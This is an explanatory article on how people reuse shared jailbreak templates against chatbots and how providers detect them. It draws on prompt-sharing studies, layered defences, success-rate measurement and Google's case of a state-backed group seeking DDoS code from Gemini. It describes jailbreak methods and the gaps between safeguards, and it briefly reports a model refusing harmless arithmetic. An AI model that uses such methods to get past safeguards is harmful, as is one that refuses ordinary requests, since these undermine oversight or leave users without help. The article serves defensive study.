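# Reused public jailbreak prompts: what happens when people copy a shared template and change the request, and how AI providers detect it

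## How a shared jailbreak prompt is built, and what it has to get past

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model that gets it to give help its developers trained it, or set it up, to refuse. People have traded jailbreaks publicly on Reddit, Discord and prompt-collection websites since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Writing a good one can take skill, but using someone else's takes almost none. The user copies the text, adds a new request at the end, and perhaps tries again if the model refuses.

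AI providers such as OpenAI, Anthropic (which makes Claude) and Google (which makes Gemini) run their models on their own machines, so they can see incoming prompts and block them. But anyone can download an open-weight model and run it where the provider can't see the prompts. A jailbreak prompt then has to get past only the refusals trained into the model and any safeguards the new operator adds.

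### Template and payload

Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, write a jailbreak prompt as

$$x = e \mid p$$

where $x$ is the whole prompt, $e$ is the reusable part and $p$ is the harmful request. The bar just means that the two are joined end to end. They call $e$ the exploit; "template" is the plainer word. The request $p$ is the payload. Two people who copy the same template send:

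- TEMPLATE | REQUEST A
- TEMPLATE | REQUEST B

A shared jailbreak prompt combines a template, which users usually copy letter for letter, with a payload, the request each user adds. Many of the templates that circulated in 2023 ended in a marked blank, which users filled in without changing anything else. Users need both parts because the template contains no request, and a trained model will often refuse a harmful request sent without the template.

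A template that works with many different requests is a universal jailbreak. Many jailbreaks are not universal. For example, a long story written to coax one kind of scene out of a model stops working when someone swaps in an unrelated request. People pass around the universal ones, usually without a request attached. Piet and colleagues examined 2,674 prompts that users of forums and prompt-sharing sites had marked as jailbreaks, and found 866 universal templates with no request and only 72 with one.

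This is why the practice is cheap. The author of a template does the work once, and everyone after that pays only the cost of pasting. A single-purpose jailbreak costs more per use, Piet and colleagues argue, because nobody can reuse it for anything else. Nor does the supply hang on a few dedicated people. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, counted 803 accounts that had shared jailbreak prompts, and 632 of them had done so exactly once. (At the other end, 28 accounts kept refining theirs for more than 100 days.)

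Reusing a template makes it easier to detect, because the template stays the same while the payload changes from user to user. Providers can also find templates in the places where users find them. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) lists social media, messaging platforms and hacker forums among the places the company watches. A small language model that Piet and colleagues prompted with a few examples split prompts into template and payload with 95% accuracy. Once a provider has isolated a template, it can search for it in other prompts, whatever the payload. Detectors trained on copied templates catch nearly all of them, at least while new templates resemble old ones.

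### The layers a request meets

Suppose someone copies a template and sends TEMPLATE | REQUEST A to a commercial chatbot. Providers use different defenses against it and publish only some of them. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), written before the release of GPT-6 Astra, lists refusals trained into the model, classifiers around it, and later detection and disruption. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), separate classifiers for inputs and outputs are now standard for frontier models.

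The **prompt check** uses a classifier, a separate model that labels text as allowed or not allowed, to read the prompt before the main model answers. The classifier reads the whole template, so this is the natural place to recognise a copied one. But it runs before there is an answer, so it can't distinguish a jailbreak that would have worked from one the model would have refused. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes an open-weight classifier that only supplies a score. The application around it then decides whether to let the prompt through, block it, send it to a larger model, ask the user what they meant, log it or hand it to a human. When a classifier flags a likely request for spam or malware, Anthropic can also add instructions to the main model's prompt to steer the reply.

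A provider can update this layer quickly. Piet and colleagues retrained their detector every week. They point out that retraining a frontier model is slow and expensive, so its refusals are often months behind the latest jailbreaks. The difficulty with a detector is keeping its error rates low. The false negative rate is the share of jailbreaks it misses, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless prompts it wrongly flags. Because harmless prompts vastly outnumber jailbreaks, even a small false positive rate produces many false alarms. In a hypothetical set of a million prompts that includes 1,000 jailbreaks, a detector with a 1% false positive rate would flag about 10,000 harmless prompts, ten times the number of jailbreaks.

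**The model's own safety training** is the layer the template was written to defeat. If the prompt check lets the request through, the model reads the template and payload together, along with the rest of the conversation. The model is trained to refuse harmful requests or to answer only the harmless part.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests of this layer alone, with the production classifiers switched off. On a fixed set of hostile prompts about cybersecurity, the older GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59.0% and Astra refused 91.5%. On a set about high-risk biology, Sol refused 5.8% and Astra refused 97.3%. Sol's scores are low partly because OpenAI built the prompts to beat earlier models, and the company warns that the results do not describe ordinary traffic. Still, the increase suggests that this layer can improve a great deal. The improvement comes with a newly trained model,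 so a template that works today may keep working until one is released, unless another layer catches it.

Some providers also monitor the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while writing an answer. OpenAI's system pauses the response when it detects a suspicious pattern, and a separate check then decides whether the content is harmful. Engineers have to train new monitors for each model, but the effort seems worthwhile because Anthropic found that its internal probes and external classifiers each caught things the other missed.

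The **answer check** comes after the model has replied, so a classifier can judge the reply instead of guessing from the prompt. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) tests a design in which the model gets its finished reply back without the prompt and judges whether it is harmful. If it judges so, the user sees a refusal instead. Because the model doesn't see the template during this review, the template's story can't directly influence its judgment. That makes the check useful against templates nobody has seen before. The drawback, presumably, is that some answers are hard to judge without the question, and other systems give the checker both.

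In an earlier version of that design, one layer could switch off the rest. A classifier first sorted requests by risk and passed the ones it rated safe to the model with no defence. It rated 116 of 300 harmful test requests safe, and those 116 accounted for 73% of the successful attacks.

**Review of the account.** The defenses described so far work on one conversation, and often on one message. Later review can also use the account's history and activity on other accounts. It can find five refusals before an answer, the same template sent from other accounts, or requests that look unremarkable individually but are harmful together. Anthropic summarizes individual interactions and then examines the summaries to find harm that shows only in aggregate. Nobody is waiting for a reply at this stage, so a provider can use tools that need more time or computing power. Anthropic pairs its real-time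 classifiers with more powerful offline ones.

The review comes too late to stop the answer that prompted it, but it can affect later ones, because the provider may apply a stricter refusal policy to the account, limit its access or ban it. Investigators can change what they look for without retraining anything, although a single case may take them a long time. Their findings also help improve the faster layers. Google reported in November 2025 that it had used its findings about malicious users to strengthen both its classifiers and its model.

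It is tempting to multiply the layers together. If each of two layers lets through 10% of jailbreaks, surely only 1% get past both? That holds only if they fail independently. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the general expression for two layers that judge the same input:

$$\text{share passing both} = ab + \rho\sqrt{ab\,(1-a)(1-b)}$$

Here $a$ is the share of jailbreaks that passes the first layer, $b$ is the share that passes the second, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their failures. With both shares at 10% and a correlation of 0.5, 5.5% of jailbreaks pass both layers, instead of the 1% that multiplying the two shares would give. A second layer still helps, but less than it would if the failures were independent.

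When Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven safeguards around older open-weight models, more attacks got through the full stack than separate measurements of the safeguards predicted, wherever the data could distinguish the actual rate from the predicted one. The stack also refused 83% of harmless test prompts, against a predicted 60%. Their attacker was an automated search that adapted to the defences, so the figures are weak evidence about pasted templates. With either kind of attack, though, the protection a stack gives depends on how often its safeguards fail together. OpenAI trains Astra's refusals on biology separately from its classifiers to make such joint failures less likely.

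### What makes misuse low in sophistication

Misuse is low in sophistication when the user contributes only the request and perhaps some persistence, and relies on other people's work for the rest. This can be true even when the template is ingenious, the request is grave, or the user belongs to a well-funded state group. Computer Weekly, reporting on findings that Google released in January 2025, described threat actors (the people and groups that security investigators track for malicious activity) engaged in "low-effort experimentation" with publicly known jailbreak prompts.

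A pretext is a false claim about who is asking or why, and using one often takes no more skill than copying a shared jailbreak prompt. Google has seen people pose as students and researchers to get past Gemini's safeguards. Providers may have no shared text to match, and a real student can truthfully write the same sentence.

Automated search is at the other end of the scale. A program generates and tests large numbers of prompts and keeps the ones that work. Piet and colleagues left these attacks out of their data because they are rarer, expensive to run and require expertise. At the frontier, one measured portion of OpenAI's automated search for weaknesses in Astra took an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours, counting only the computing used by the model under test. If someone publishes a template that a search found, the next person who pastes it supplies only the payload, so that use counts as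 reuse of a shared template even though a search produced the text.

Instructions hidden in documents are a separate problem from jailbreaks, though people often group the two together. An outsider plants text in a web page or file, and an AI agent reads it while working for somebody else. OpenAI calls this indirect prompt injection and tests for it separately from users' direct attempts to override the developer's instructions. The difference matters most for account review. Someone who pastes a jailbreak wants the forbidden answer, but the account holder in an indirect injection is usually the victim, so a ban would punish the wrong person.

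### Answered, usable, harmful

Reports of misuse tend to say that a jailbreak "worked", which can mean that the model answered, that the answer was usable, or that harm followed. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the forbidden help as judged by a study's own test, so the rate depends on the test used.

The crudest test looks for phrases of refusal and counts their absence as success. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) made the case against it. Many automated tests greatly overstated how well jailbreaks worked compared with human judgement, and the jailbreaks that got past safety training also tended to make the model worse at the task. The benchmark's scoring instructions therefore ask whether the reply refused ($r = 1$ if so, otherwise 0), how specific it was ($s$, from 1 to 5) and how convincing ($c$, also 1 to 5):

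$$z = (1-r)\,\frac{s+c-2}{8}$$

A refusal scores zero. So does a reply that does not refuse but is as vague and unconvincing as it could be.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the results of the two tests can differ. The researchers tried eight kinds of attack on three small open-weight models. One kind succeeded in 144 of 150 cases (96.0%) by the refusal-phrase test, but in only 4 of 150 (2.7%) when another model scored the replies by the StrongREJECT criteria. Of 50 replies they read from one of the models, 31 merely restated the request. The scoring model can also make mistakes, so 2.7% is not a definitive figure either, but reporting a 96% success rate would have been badly misleading.

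The number of tries also matters, because studies commonly count a request as a success if any one reply passes. If tries are independent and each succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $K$ tries is $1-(1-p)^K$. A 1% chance per try becomes about 60% over 90 tries, as Nguyen and colleagues note. A success rate is therefore hard to interpret without the number of tries. Repeated tries also help the provider, because each one leaves an entry in the account's history.

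Scoring a reply cannot establish whether it led to harm. That also depends on whether the user acted on the answer, whether it did what they wanted, and whether they could have managed without it. The last question is about uplift, the field's term for what an attacker can do with the model's help that they could not do as well otherwise. OpenAI says it worries less about a single biology answer getting past one layer of safeguards, because it hypothesises that an attacker would need repeated, tailored troubleshooting over many steps. That seems reasonable for a biological weapon, but it applies poorly to a fraudulent email, where one usable answer may be all the user needed.

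## JailbreakChat and the first measurements of shared prompts, 2023

In early 2023 Alex Albert, a computer science student at the University of Washington, created JailbreakChat, a website for sharing jailbreak prompts. He posted prompts he had seen on Reddit and other forums, plus some of his own, and let visitors add more. In his launch note on Product Hunt's *Jailbreak Chat* page, he advertised how easily people could copy and paste from the site. Albert seems to have enjoyed finding jailbreaks more than the answers they produced. Metz, in *Sidestepping ChatGPT's guardrails 'like a video game' for jailbreak enthusiasts* (2023), quotes him comparing a successful jailbreak to unlocking the next level of a game.

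New submissions were briefly vetted before they appeared. Logged-in visitors could then vote a prompt up if it had worked for them or down if it hadn't, and they could change their vote later. The page listed prompts by net votes (upvotes minus downvotes), highest first. Templates on the site ended in the same placeholder for the payload. The catalogue was small, and Piet and colleagues found 76 templates in it that had the placeholder and worked in a single message.

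### What the votes recorded

People could change their votes on JailbreakChat, so a template's net count could fall when it stopped working. The counts therefore give a rough history of which templates were popular and when. Piet and colleagues recovered 188 archived copies of the site's data, dated from February 26 to December 27, 2023. Over those ten months, one template after another became popular.

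Piet and colleagues estimated use from votes by modelling two kinds of visitor. A novice wants anything that works and picks template $i$ with a probability proportional to its net votes, $v_i$. An experienced user follows trends and picks it with a probability proportional to how fast its votes are rising, $dv_i/dt$. In either case, a template with a negative value gets a probability of zero. Suppose a site has two templates. The first has 900 net votes and gains one a day, and the second has 100 and gains nine a day. The novice picks the first template 90% of the time, while the experienced user picks it 10% of the time. Piet and colleagues assumed an even mix of the two kinds of visitor and used the simulated choices to build a dataset for testing jailbreak detectors.

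The two kinds of visitor are an assumption that nobody checked against real users. Each vote reflects one account holder's own standard for whether the prompt had worked, and the counts leave out people who pasted the prompt without voting. Because the page put the leaders at the top, popular templates probably collected further votes partly because they were easy to find. I would trust the counts as evidence of which templates a newcomer saw first, but much less as a ranking of which worked best.

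Templates were already becoming less effective by April 2023. Metz reported that one role-play prompt on the site, which got answers from ChatGPT's original model, worked only occasionally on the newly released GPT-4. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, expected "sort of a race" in which model updates would break some jailbreaks and people would find others. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, shared one of Albert's posts and wrote that the company was considering paying people to find weak spots. An OpenAI spokesperson said that users who kept sending prompts that broke its rules could face warnings, suspensions or bans.

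*Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* (2023) tested 78 prompts from JailbreakChat, combining each with five questions in each of eight prohibited categories. The researchers sent every combination five times to GPT-3.5 and five times to GPT-4, for a total of 31,200 queries, and judged the answers by hand. The queries cost $402.21, or about 1.3 cents each, so trying a single question with all 78 prompts would have cost about a dollar.

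### 1,405 jailbreaks from 14 sources

JailbreakChat supplied only 79 of the 1,405 jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues found among 15,140 prompts of all kinds, which people had shared between December 2022 and December 2023. They collected the prompts from three Reddit forums, six Discord servers, three websites and two existing datasets. FlowGPT, a general prompt-sharing site where users tag their own uploads, supplied 405 of the jailbreaks, more than any other source.

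The researchers mostly relied on users' own tags to decide what counted as a jailbreak. Three people then checked a random sample of 200 jailbreaks and 200 ordinary prompts, and agreed with one another almost perfectly. But when Piet and colleagues went through the released data, which held more prompts than the study had counted, they discarded 1,036 from FlowGPT as single-purpose role-play stories. The 1,405 is therefore better read as a count of prompts that people called jailbreaks than as a count of reusable templates.

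To find prompts that were versions of each other, Shen and colleagues measured how much of one prompt would have to change to turn it into another, and linked pairs that were similar enough. This produced 131 clusters of prompts, which they call communities. About 91% of them had fewer than nine prompts. A typical small community appeared on two sources, came from two accounts, and had 42 days between its first and last appearance.

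Eleven communities were larger and lasted much longer, more than 200 days on average. The earliest began on a Reddit forum on January 8, 2023. Variants appeared elsewhere about a month later, and people were still posting them in October, 276 days after the first. The shortest-lived of the eleven lasted 68 days and the longest 280. These figures measure how long people kept posting similar texts, not how long the texts worked. They also stop at the end of 2023, so a community that first appeared in August could not reach 200 days.

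Shen and colleagues suggest that a few prompts lasted so long because people share and adapt prompts that prove effective, while the rest vanish soon after someone posts them. That is plausible, but their own tests support it only weakly. On GPT-3.5, a sample of 129 prompts from the smaller communities had an average success rate of 64.4%, close to the 68.5% for prompts from the large ones. Luck and early exposure may have mattered as much as effectiveness.

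Most prompts started on Reddit or Discord and reached the websites an average of 23 days later. The delay was sometimes deliberate. One community's prompts took 142 days to get from Discord to Reddit, and the researchers found comments in which members asked each other not to post the prompts publicly, to avoid detection. In September 2023 the websites became the main place to share jailbreaks, and more than 75% of those posted from then on appeared there.

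### How the study tested them

Shen and colleagues took 13 kinds of use that OpenAI's policy restricted at the time, leaving out child sexual abuse, and had GPT-4 write 30 questions for each. They reviewed the questions by hand. From each of the eleven large communities they chose five templates: the earliest, the latest, the one most similar to the rest, and two at random. They then asked every question with every template five times:

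$$13 \times 30 \times 11 \times 5 \times 5 = 107{,}250$$

Six models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, responded to the full set. An attempt succeeded if the reply answered the question. If the question asked how to make a botnet, a reply that only explained what a botnet is counted as a failure. A template that succeeded in one of five attempts at a question scored 20% on that question.

There were too many replies to read by hand, so the researchers had a language model, ChatGLM, label them. With no examples in its prompt, it agreed with human labels on only 60.5% of a 400-reply sample, because it passed far too many replies. Adding 15 labelled examples raised agreement to 89.8%. That is decent for a study of this size, but differences of a few percentage points deserve little weight. The labels also don't measure whether an answer was correct or useful.

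The choice of questions matters even more for reading the results. The 13 categories ran from malware and fraud to legal opinions, financial advice and political campaigning, which OpenAI restricted but which GPT-3.5 often helped with anyway. Without any template it answered 41.0% of the questions. With one, the average rose to 68.5%. The overall figure blurs together some very different cases:

| Category, on the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 | No template | Average template |
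|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 0.7% | 63.2% |
| Illegal activity | 5.3% | 51.7% |
| Malware | 8.7% | 64.0% |
| Financial advice | 80.0% | 74.6% |
| Political lobbying | 96.7% | 89.6% |

A copied template made the model far more likely to answer requests it normally refused, but less likely to answer those it normally accepted. Some of the role-plays were scripted so narrowly that the model turned down an ordinary request for campaign emails as out of character.

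### The same templates on three versions of GPT-3.5

OpenAI kept dated versions of GPT-3.5 available, so Shen and colleagues could test the same templates and questions on each one. They used the versions of March 1, June 13 and November 6, 2023, with 55 templates from the large communities and the 129 from smaller ones.

| Version | No template | Large communities, average | Large communities, best | Smaller communities, average | Smaller communities, best |
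|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 1 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% | 64.4% | 100% |
| June 13 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% | 61.4% | 100% |
| November 6 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% | 16.2% | 86.7% |

The success rate hardly changed between the March and June versions, although most of the large communities had appeared by then. It fell sharply in the November version, where 39 of the 55 templates from large communities (about 71%) dropped below 10%, including the ones that had worked best before.

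The first column makes the collapse more interesting. Asked the questions plainly, the November version answered as many as the March version had, so it had not become stricter about the subjects. It had become stricter about the templates. In fact the average template had become worse than useless: someone who pasted one got an answer about 10% of the time, and someone who just asked got one about 42% of the time. (That comparison leans on the milder categories, since a plain request for help with fraud still had little chance.)

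The researchers then tried the failed templates with harmless requests, such as asking for the result of 1 + 1. The November version refused those too. Because the requests were harmless, the model, or some filter in front of it, must have been reacting to the template. Shen and colleagues suspected that OpenAI had added an unannounced safeguard against jailbreaks.

I think that inference is sound, but it leaves two questions open. The first is whether the refusals came from a separate classifier that read the prompt or from new safety training that taught the model to refuse such texts. An outsider who sees only the replies can't easily tell. The second is whether the system had learned to recognize these particular templates or refused them because of their content, since a template that openly asks a model to drop its rules gives it a reason to refuse whatever follows. The results from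 the smaller communities suggest slightly more strongly that it had learned particular templates. Three of those 129 templates still succeeded more than 80% of the time, two of them from Discord and one from FlowGPT. OpenAI may not have come across them, but three templates are little evidence, and they may have differed from the others in ways unrelated to how well known they were.

Refusing to do a sum does no harm when the prompt contains a known jailbreak, because hardly anyone pastes one to do arithmetic. But Shen and colleagues found that most jailbreaks were similar in meaning to ordinary prompts for games and role-play, so a safeguard that reacted to the general style would also refuse many innocent users.

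These measurements cover 2023 models, and the decline has continued since. *JailMeter* (2026) retested 11 published jailbreak methods on 12 Llama and GPT models and found that success generally fell with newer models, most clearly within a single model family. The exceptions included some small models that resisted complicated jailbreaks only because they couldn't follow the instructions, so a failed jailbreak isn't always evidence of a defence. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that fixed templates had a success rate close to zero on both models. Yet prompts from 2023 were still circulating in 2026, which suggests that people don't reliably stop sharing a template when it stops working.

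### Who copies what, and how soon

None of this shows an individual deciding to copy. That would take a record of which prompts a person saw, whether the person saw them work, and what the person typed next. An online game called Tensor Trust recorded something close to this.

Researchers released the game in 2023. Each player protects a virtual bank account by writing instructions for a language model, and tries to rob other players' accounts by sending text to their models. An attack succeeds only if the model replies "access granted" and nothing else. This is direct prompt injection, since the attackers type the text themselves. The attack history is useful because it shows players the full text of every attack on their account, the model's reply and whether the attack worked.

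Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *What Victims Take Away*, analysed all 563,349 recorded attacks from June 2023 to February 2024. They compared texts for the same player at the same moment, because active players both send and receive many attacks, so comparing players who reused attacks with players who didn't would be misleading. For each new attack text a player received, they chose up to five others that had been sent to similar accounts in the previous 24 hours but not to this player. They then checked which of these texts, received or not, the player used against someone else within a week.

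| Text | Reused within a week |
|---|---|
| Circulating, but never reached the player | 0.03% |
| Received, and failed | 0.72% |
| Received, and nearly worked | 1.0% |
| Received, and revealed the access code | 7.4% |
| Received, and beat the player's defence | 10.0% |

Despite the large gap between 0.03% and 10.0%, the 0.03% is very weak evidence of how often people reuse a template posted on a site like JailbreakChat. "Circulating" here means that other players were sending the text to each other. The game had no public board where a player could have found it, so most players had probably never seen these texts.

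Comparing only received attacks is fairer, because the player could read all of them. Players reused successful ones about 14 times as often as failed ones. After Chen and colleagues adjusted for the text, the defence it was used on and the player who sent it, a 7.3 percentage point difference in reuse remained. In near misses, the model's reply began with "access granted" but continued, so the game scored a failure. Most near misses looked like successes to a person who read the replies without knowing the score, yet players reused them about as rarely as other failures.

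Players also copied quickly. Of the reuse of successful attacks within two weeks, 81% came within the first day. Texts that a player had received before first using them succeeded 16.4% of the time, against 4.1% for texts that the attacker was the first to use. The received texts made up 8.9% of the attacks in this part of the analysis but 23.2% of the successful ones.

Most players who reused an attack they had received were already attacking others. Among players who had attacked nobody in the previous week, receiving a successful attack instead of a failed one raised the chance of reuse by only 0.4 percentage points, compared with 17.4 points among those who had made 50 or more attacks. Only six of the 3,244 players who attacked others began with a text they had received. Seeing an attack succeed affected which text players used but had almost no effect on whether they attacked.

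I wouldn't apply any of the game's percentages to real misuse. Its players chose to join and were interested in AI. The game rewarded attacks, the money was virtual, and players risked nothing comparable to a banned account or a criminal charge. Everyone wanted the same two words from the model, so there was no request to change. The game also told players at once whether an attack had worked, whereas someone who copies a jailbreak has to judge the answer for themselves and often has only strangers' votes to go on beforehand. The researchers also didn't assign attacks at random.

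There is better evidence for the general habit of copying shared jailbreak prompts, because it also appears in real conversations. *WildChat* (2024), a collection of a million logged ChatGPT conversations, contains many jailbreak prompts that are exact copies of ones circulating online. The researchers tracked the seven most prominent, and an automated filter flagged replies to the most successful one in 71.16% of uses. The filter looks for offensive or disallowed content, so it can count a string of insults as a success and miss a calm, useful answer to a criminal question. Users clearly copied these prompts, but the logs don't show whether they had first seen them work.

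If the one-day figure held outside the game, it would matter to a provider, because a detector retrained every week would usually be updated only after the people who had just watched a template succeed had already tried it. But new people keep finding a template for as long as it stays online, and the big prompt communities of 2023 circulated for months, so much of a template's use could still come after the detector's first update.

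## A state-backed group pastes public prompts into Gemini to ask for DDoS code

In January 2025 Google described a government-backed hacking group that had pasted public jailbreak templates into Gemini and added requests for code, including code for a distributed denial of service (DDoS) tool. A DDoS attack floods a website or other service with traffic from many machines. The case comes from Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025), a study of how hackers and propagandists working for governments had used the Gemini web app. A Google spokesperson said the team did the research during 2024, according to TechTarget's *Google details adversarial AI activity on Gemini*.

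Google doesn't name the group or its country, or date the session, so nobody outside the company can check the case. The evidence is still unusually direct, because Google could see what a known hacking group typed and what the model replied. The prompt-sharing sites of 2023 recorded only what people posted and voted for.

### What the group asked for

The group copied public jailbreak prompts and added basic instructions for two coding tasks. One was to encode text from a file and write it to an executable, a file that a computer runs as a program. The other was to write a DDoS tool in Python.

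For the encoding task, Gemini supplied a Python script that converted Base64 to hex. Both are common ways of writing data as plain characters, and converting between them doesn't change the data itself. The group then asked for the same code in VBScript, an old scripting language for Windows, and Gemini refused. The group also put the DDoS request into a different public jailbreak prompt. Gemini refused that too, and the group abandoned the session.

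| Prompt | Request | Gemini's response |
|---|---|---|
| First public prompts | Encode text and write it to an executable | A script converting Base64 to hex |
| Follow-up | The same script in VBScript | Refusal |
| First public prompts | A DDoS tool in Python | No separate result given |
| Another public prompt | A DDoS tool in Python | Refusal, after which the group left |

Google calls the whole episode a failed jailbreak, so Gemini presumably refused the DDoS request in the third row as well.

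The conversion script is barely evidence against that verdict, because programmers often convert Base64 to hex and Gemini would almost certainly have written the script for anyone who asked without the template. The group therefore seems to have gained nothing from the template, although a test that looks for refusal phrases would have counted the reply as a success.

Gemini answered a harmless request that came with a public template, so Google can't have been blocking every prompt that contained that text. By contrast, the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 refused even to add 1 and 1 when the sum came with a known template. Gemini's refusal to write the DDoS code is harder to interpret, because it may have been a reaction to the template, the request or both. Sending the same request without a template would have helped to show which, but Google reports no such comparison.

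The VBScript refusal is odder, since both versions of the script would have done the same job. Google doesn't explain it. A filter may have treated VBScript as a warning sign because malware authors use it. The conversation may also have looked more suspicious by then, or Gemini may have answered differently by chance, as language models do. The refusal can't have hindered a hacking group much, because a beginner could write the conversion in either language.

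### Code that looks ordinary by itself

Requests like the conversion script fall into what OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) calls a "gray zone" of requests that could be innocent or abusive depending on their context, such as translating a text, modifying code or creating a website. One case in the report involved a Russian-speaking malware developer with several ChatGPT accounts. ChatGPT refused direct requests for malicious programs but supplied pieces of code with legitimate uses, which OpenAI thinks the developer probably combined elsewhere.

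A filter that sees one request at a time can't do much about this. Refusing every Base64 conversion would frustrate many programmers while barely hindering hackers. OpenAI therefore looks for patterns in a threat actor's behavior instead of judging each exchange by itself.

Google also relied on knowing who was asking. The Chinese groups in its study used Gemini much as an IT administrator would, to troubleshoot and automate routine work. One group asked for help with Impacket, a Python toolkit for network protocols. People commonly use Impacket for harmless purposes, but Google judged the request malicious from what it knew about the group.

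In the DDoS case, though, the harmless conversion request came inside a jailbreak prompt, which gave the provider a reason to look at the account that the conversion alone would not have given. This is a reason to detect copied templates even when the request inside them is harmless. The provider can still answer the request, record the match and see what the account asks for next.

### A handful of cases

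Google found only a "handful" of cases in which government-backed groups tried public jailbreak prompts. Much like JailbreakChat's visitors, these groups changed only the final instruction, for example to ask for ransomware. Google saw no original or persistent attempts at prompt attacks. Some users rephrased a refused request or resent it, and Google reports that this failed too.

Other requests concerned Google's own products. Hackers asked about advanced phishing techniques for Gmail, ways around the checks on new Google accounts, and code for a Chrome infostealer, a program that steals saved passwords and other data from the browser. Google says all of these attempts failed and that Gemini gave safety responses and general, neutral advice about coding and security.

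The report does not link these requests to jailbreak prompts. A later summary from Google's security consultancy, Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026), does, listing account verification among the safeguards hackers had tried to bypass with public jailbreaks. The original report is the better source because it describes the attempts in more detail and treats them separately.

A handful of jailbreak attempts is few for the number of groups involved. Google identified Gemini use by more than 40 hacking groups from China, Iran, North Korea and Russia, and by groups from more than a dozen other countries. But Google doesn't say how many accounts, sessions or prompts it examined, so readers can't work out how often these groups tried a jailbreak.

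The failures also don't establish a low success rate. Suppose that "a handful" means five independent attempts, each with the same chance $p$ of success. The chance that all five fail is $(1-p)^5$, so templates that worked about 45% of the time would still fail five times in a row in about one in 20 such sets. The real attempts were probably not independent, since hackers may have used similar templates against the same defences, which weakens the evidence further. Google's finding is good evidence about what happened in these sessions, but it tells us little about how Gemini would have fared against public templates in general.

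### Whose prompts Google could see

Google started with groups it already tracked. It matched the technical signals it uses to follow their infrastructure to activity on its own services, and analysts then reviewed the prompts with help from a language model. The data would leave out groups Google had never identified and known groups whose Gemini accounts it had failed to link to them. The groups that hide best may also take the most care over their prompts, so the study may understate how much effort hackers put into jailbreaks.

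The study also covers just one product. Google linked only three Russian hacking groups to Gemini and found that most of their use looked benign. It didn't know why they used Gemini so little, but suggested that they may have avoided platforms Western companies can monitor by using Russian tools or running models on their own machines. They may also have preferred other Western models. The study wouldn't include any jailbreaks they tried on those other models or tools.

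Google's evidence also largely leaves out ordinary criminals. For financially motivated hackers, Google relied on underground advertisements and press reports instead of an equivalent review of their Gemini prompts. This is a serious gap because less skilled criminals might gain more from a copied jailbreak than a state-backed group would.

The finding about copied prompts is probably more reliable than the finding that nobody tried original ones. Reviewers can search for a public template, but they have to recognise a new jailbreak from its content and the model's reply. Google doesn't say how many new jailbreaks its reviewers might have missed.

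### What "unsuccessful" can mean

Google was judging its own product and had an interest in the result. On the day it published the study, its president of global affairs wrote that defenders were still ahead "for now" and called for government policies to help American AI companies keep their lead. News coverage isn't an independent check either, because the accounts of the DDoS case in *Google’s Gemini is helping hackers work faster but hasn’t unlocked new attacks* (Lazzaro, 2025) and Computer Weekly both come from Google's report.

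Researchers at the security companies SentinelOne and Check Point told TechTarget that Google's findings matched what they had seen: hackers mostly used AI to speed up everyday work. But they had no separate view of the DDoS session, so their agreement does little to confirm that Gemini's refusals held.

Google's broadest claim is that Gemini supplied no malware, and nothing else that an attacker could plausibly have used in a successful campaign. The claim follows the failed requests about Gmail, Chrome and account verification, and may refer only to them. It would be hard to defend as a description of the whole study, because an Iranian group known as APT42 used Gemini to craft phishing material, some of it tailored to a US defence organisation. A North Korean group received several versions of code for recording from a webcam, and another received short pieces of code that check whether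 a program is running inside a virtual machine. Malware can use such checks to hide its behaviour from security analysts.

This is consistent with the narrower claim that the copied jailbreaks failed, because Google doesn't say that any of those groups used one. But Gemini could resist every pasted template and still answer other requests that help the hackers who pasted them.

Looking back in March 2026, Mandiant wrote that state-backed groups had been "largely unsuccessful" at getting past safeguards or gaining new offensive abilities. "Largely" allows for exceptions that the 2025 report didn't mention, but one word in a summary isn't enough to show that there were any.

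Google also can't know what the group did after Gemini refused to supply the code and the group left. It may have given up on the tool, written it without help or asked another model. OpenAI reports that the threat actors it bans increasingly appear to use several AI models, but says it can't independently verify what they do off its platform.

Even a successful request might have added little to what the group could already do. A DDoS attack needs many machines to send the traffic, which a Python script doesn't provide. Gemini would have saved the group the time it takes to write the script, minus the time spent finding prompts and checking the code.

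### Why skilled hackers might not try harder

A state-backed group could presumably have put more work into a jailbreak than pasting two prompts. The simplest explanation for why it didn't is that Gemini would already do most of what such groups wanted without a jailbreak. They asked it to find bugs in code, explain published vulnerabilities, translate documents and gather information on organisations they might attack. Google concluded that Gemini helped hackers work faster but didn't give them new abilities.

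Alex Delamotte, a threat researcher at SentinelOne, similarly told TechTarget that hackers had a "huge breadth of opportunity" to generate useful code without breaking a model's rules. She gave the example of a Chinese group that asked Gemini for code to access Windows event logs remotely. She compared this to red teams, the security testers who simulate attacks, saving time by building on open-source code.

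For a group like this, a jailbreak is worth the effort only if it produces much better code than the group's own programmers could write or find. Repeated attempts also risk exposing the account, so leaving after one refusal would be sensible if the group could easily get the tool elsewhere.

That explanation fits the evidence, but the hackers' reasons are unconfirmed. The person who pasted the prompt may have been junior, or just curious whether it worked. State backing doesn't guarantee skill, either. OpenAI described one cluster of accounts, which showed signs of working for Chinese intelligence, as technically competent but unsophisticated. Its users discussed in detail how to encrypt their malware's communications, then used a simple key that never changed. Hackers who are good at breaking into networks may also have no particular talent for writing jailbreaks.

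If the explanation is right, the small number of jailbreak attempts reflects low demand more than strong safeguards in Gemini. Demand could rise as models gain abilities that hackers can't easily match themselves, because hackers would then have more reason to work for a forbidden answer.

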